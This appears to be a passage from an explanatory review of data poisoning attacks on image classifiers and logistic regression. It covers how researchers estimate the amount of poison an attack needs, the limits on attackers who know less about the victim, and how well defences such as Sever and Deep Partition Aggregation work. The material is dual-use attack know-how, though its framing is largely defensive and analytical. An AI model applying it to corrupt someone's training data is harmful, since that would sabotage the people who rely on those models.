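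To get a target model, the researchers take a clean model and compute the gradient step that would make it more likely to misclassify that image. They then find the smallest step size that changes the prediction, which they call the poisoning distance. The model after this step is the target, and they use the threshold of Lu and colleagues to estimate how much poison an attacker would need to reach it.

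This estimate isn't a true minimum for the attack, because a different model that misclassifies the same image could be easier to reach. To see whether the estimates are still useful, the researchers compared them with the results of real gradient matching attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each of the ten true classes, they took the hardest and the easiest wrong class to induce. Both the poisoning distance and the estimated amount of poison were larger for the harder class in eight of the ten cases. The estimates for individual images varied a lot, so they are more useful for ranking groups of attacks than for predicting a single one.

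A simpler measure, which doesn't use a target model, is how often clean networks classify the image correctly during training. Among airplane images, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 that the networks most often got right and 94% of the time on the 50 they least often got right. On TinyImageNet, the measure was sometimes misleading. For one choice of wrong class, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attacks on the images predicted to be hard to attack and 25% on those predicted to be easy. Xu and colleagues think the networks had too few examples of each class for the measure to be stable.

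Adding more poison didn't always make the attack succeed on difficult images. On ten hard CIFAR-10 images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. The convergence theorem doesn't guarantee success here, because these attackers were attacking a non-convex network and could make only small changes to correctly labelled images.

### An attacker who knows less

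The greedy attacker has to simulate the victim's training, so missing knowledge makes the simulation wrong. For strongly convex models, we can bound the error.

Suppose the attacker assumes a penalty weight of C′ but the victim uses C_R. The attacker predicts a model θ′, where the average loss gradient plus C′ · θ′ is zero. Under the victim's penalty, the gradient at θ′ is (C_R − C′) · θ′. By strong convexity, the distance from θ′ to the victim's actual model is at most |C_R − C′|/C_R times the length of θ′. An attacker who assumes 0.01 when the true value is 0.02 could be off by up to half the length of θ′.

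A similar limit applies to an attacker who must substitute another dataset for the clean set. If the two sets have the same size and their average loss gradients at the predicted model differ by s, the prediction is off by less than s/C_R. With C_R = 0.01, a gradient difference of 0.01 could put the prediction off by almost 1. The victim might still make many of the same mistakes, but Suya and colleagues didn't test this.

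Attackers who don't know the victim's network can create poisoned data using a substitute network. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark in which using a substitute made attacks on single images much less effective. They assume full knowledge in their own experiments to measure the strongest threat a defender might face.

Letting the attacker replace clean images, instead of only adding poisoned ones, made little difference in a small test by Lu and colleagues. With 3% poison on MNIST, replacing random clean images lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.62 percentage points, and only adding images lowered it by 9.55. An attacker who chose which clean images to replace might do better.

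### Why limiting the allowed points helps

Suya and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that a defence could force the attacker to add more poison points by restricting which points the search can choose. Restricting the choice can't increase the maximum loss gap, so each poison point removes at most as much of the target's deficit as before. The starting deficit depends only on the clean data and the two models, so it stays the same if the defence doesn't change the clean examples.

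In the one-weight example with a target of −0.5, suppose a filter rejects every point with z below −0.5. The ten clean examples at z = 1 all pass. At the clean model, the maximum loss gap falls from 1.5 to 0.75, but the deficit is still 14.625. The minimum number of poisoning points needed to produce the target exactly rises from 12 to 24.

A stricter filter can make the target impossible to reach. Each poison point adds a copy of the penalty, which pulls the weight toward zero with a strength of 0.05 at this target. If the filter rejects everything with z below −0.05, no poison point can push the model toward the target harder than its own penalty pulls it back, so adding more points doesn't help.

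If the target is still attainable using only points that pass a fixed filter, the convergence proof still holds, with the maximum loss gap taken over those points. Such a filter therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it. The proof doesn't cover a filter whose limits the victim estimates from the poisoned data, because the set of allowed points then changes during the attack. Filters estimated this way can also fail badly, as they did against Koh and colleagues' spam attack.

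Filters also reject some clean examples. This loss may shrink the deficit along with the gap, so the attacker may not need more points.

### Defences against a related attack

The closest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested several defences against Gradient Canceling on MNIST. The most effective filter was Sever, which removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients. In these tests, it removed as many examples as the attacker had added. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

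| Victim | 3% poison, no defence | 3% poison, Sever | 100% poison, no defence | 100% poison, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 12.8 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.2 | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.6 | 23.8 | 21.1 |

Sever prevented a little under half of the damage at 3% poison, but much less when poison made up half of the dataset, probably because the poison no longer looked unusual. A victim also wouldn't normally know how many examples to remove. Two other defences did much less, each recovering less than one percentage point on all three victims at 3% poison. One removes examples with a large estimated influence on the model, and the other trains on randomly altered copies of the data.

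Lu and colleagues also tested Deep Partition Aggregation, in which the victim splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Each poison point can affect only the model trained on its part, so a few can't change a vote with a large margin. With 1,200 parts and 0.8% poison, the defence reduced the damage to logistic regression from 8.3 to 4.7 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy on clean data by about one point.

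The defence lowered the networks' accuracy more than the attack did. It reduced the attack's damage to the three-layer network from 2.3 to 1.3 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy without any poison from 98.0% to 94.7%, because each model had so few examples to learn from.
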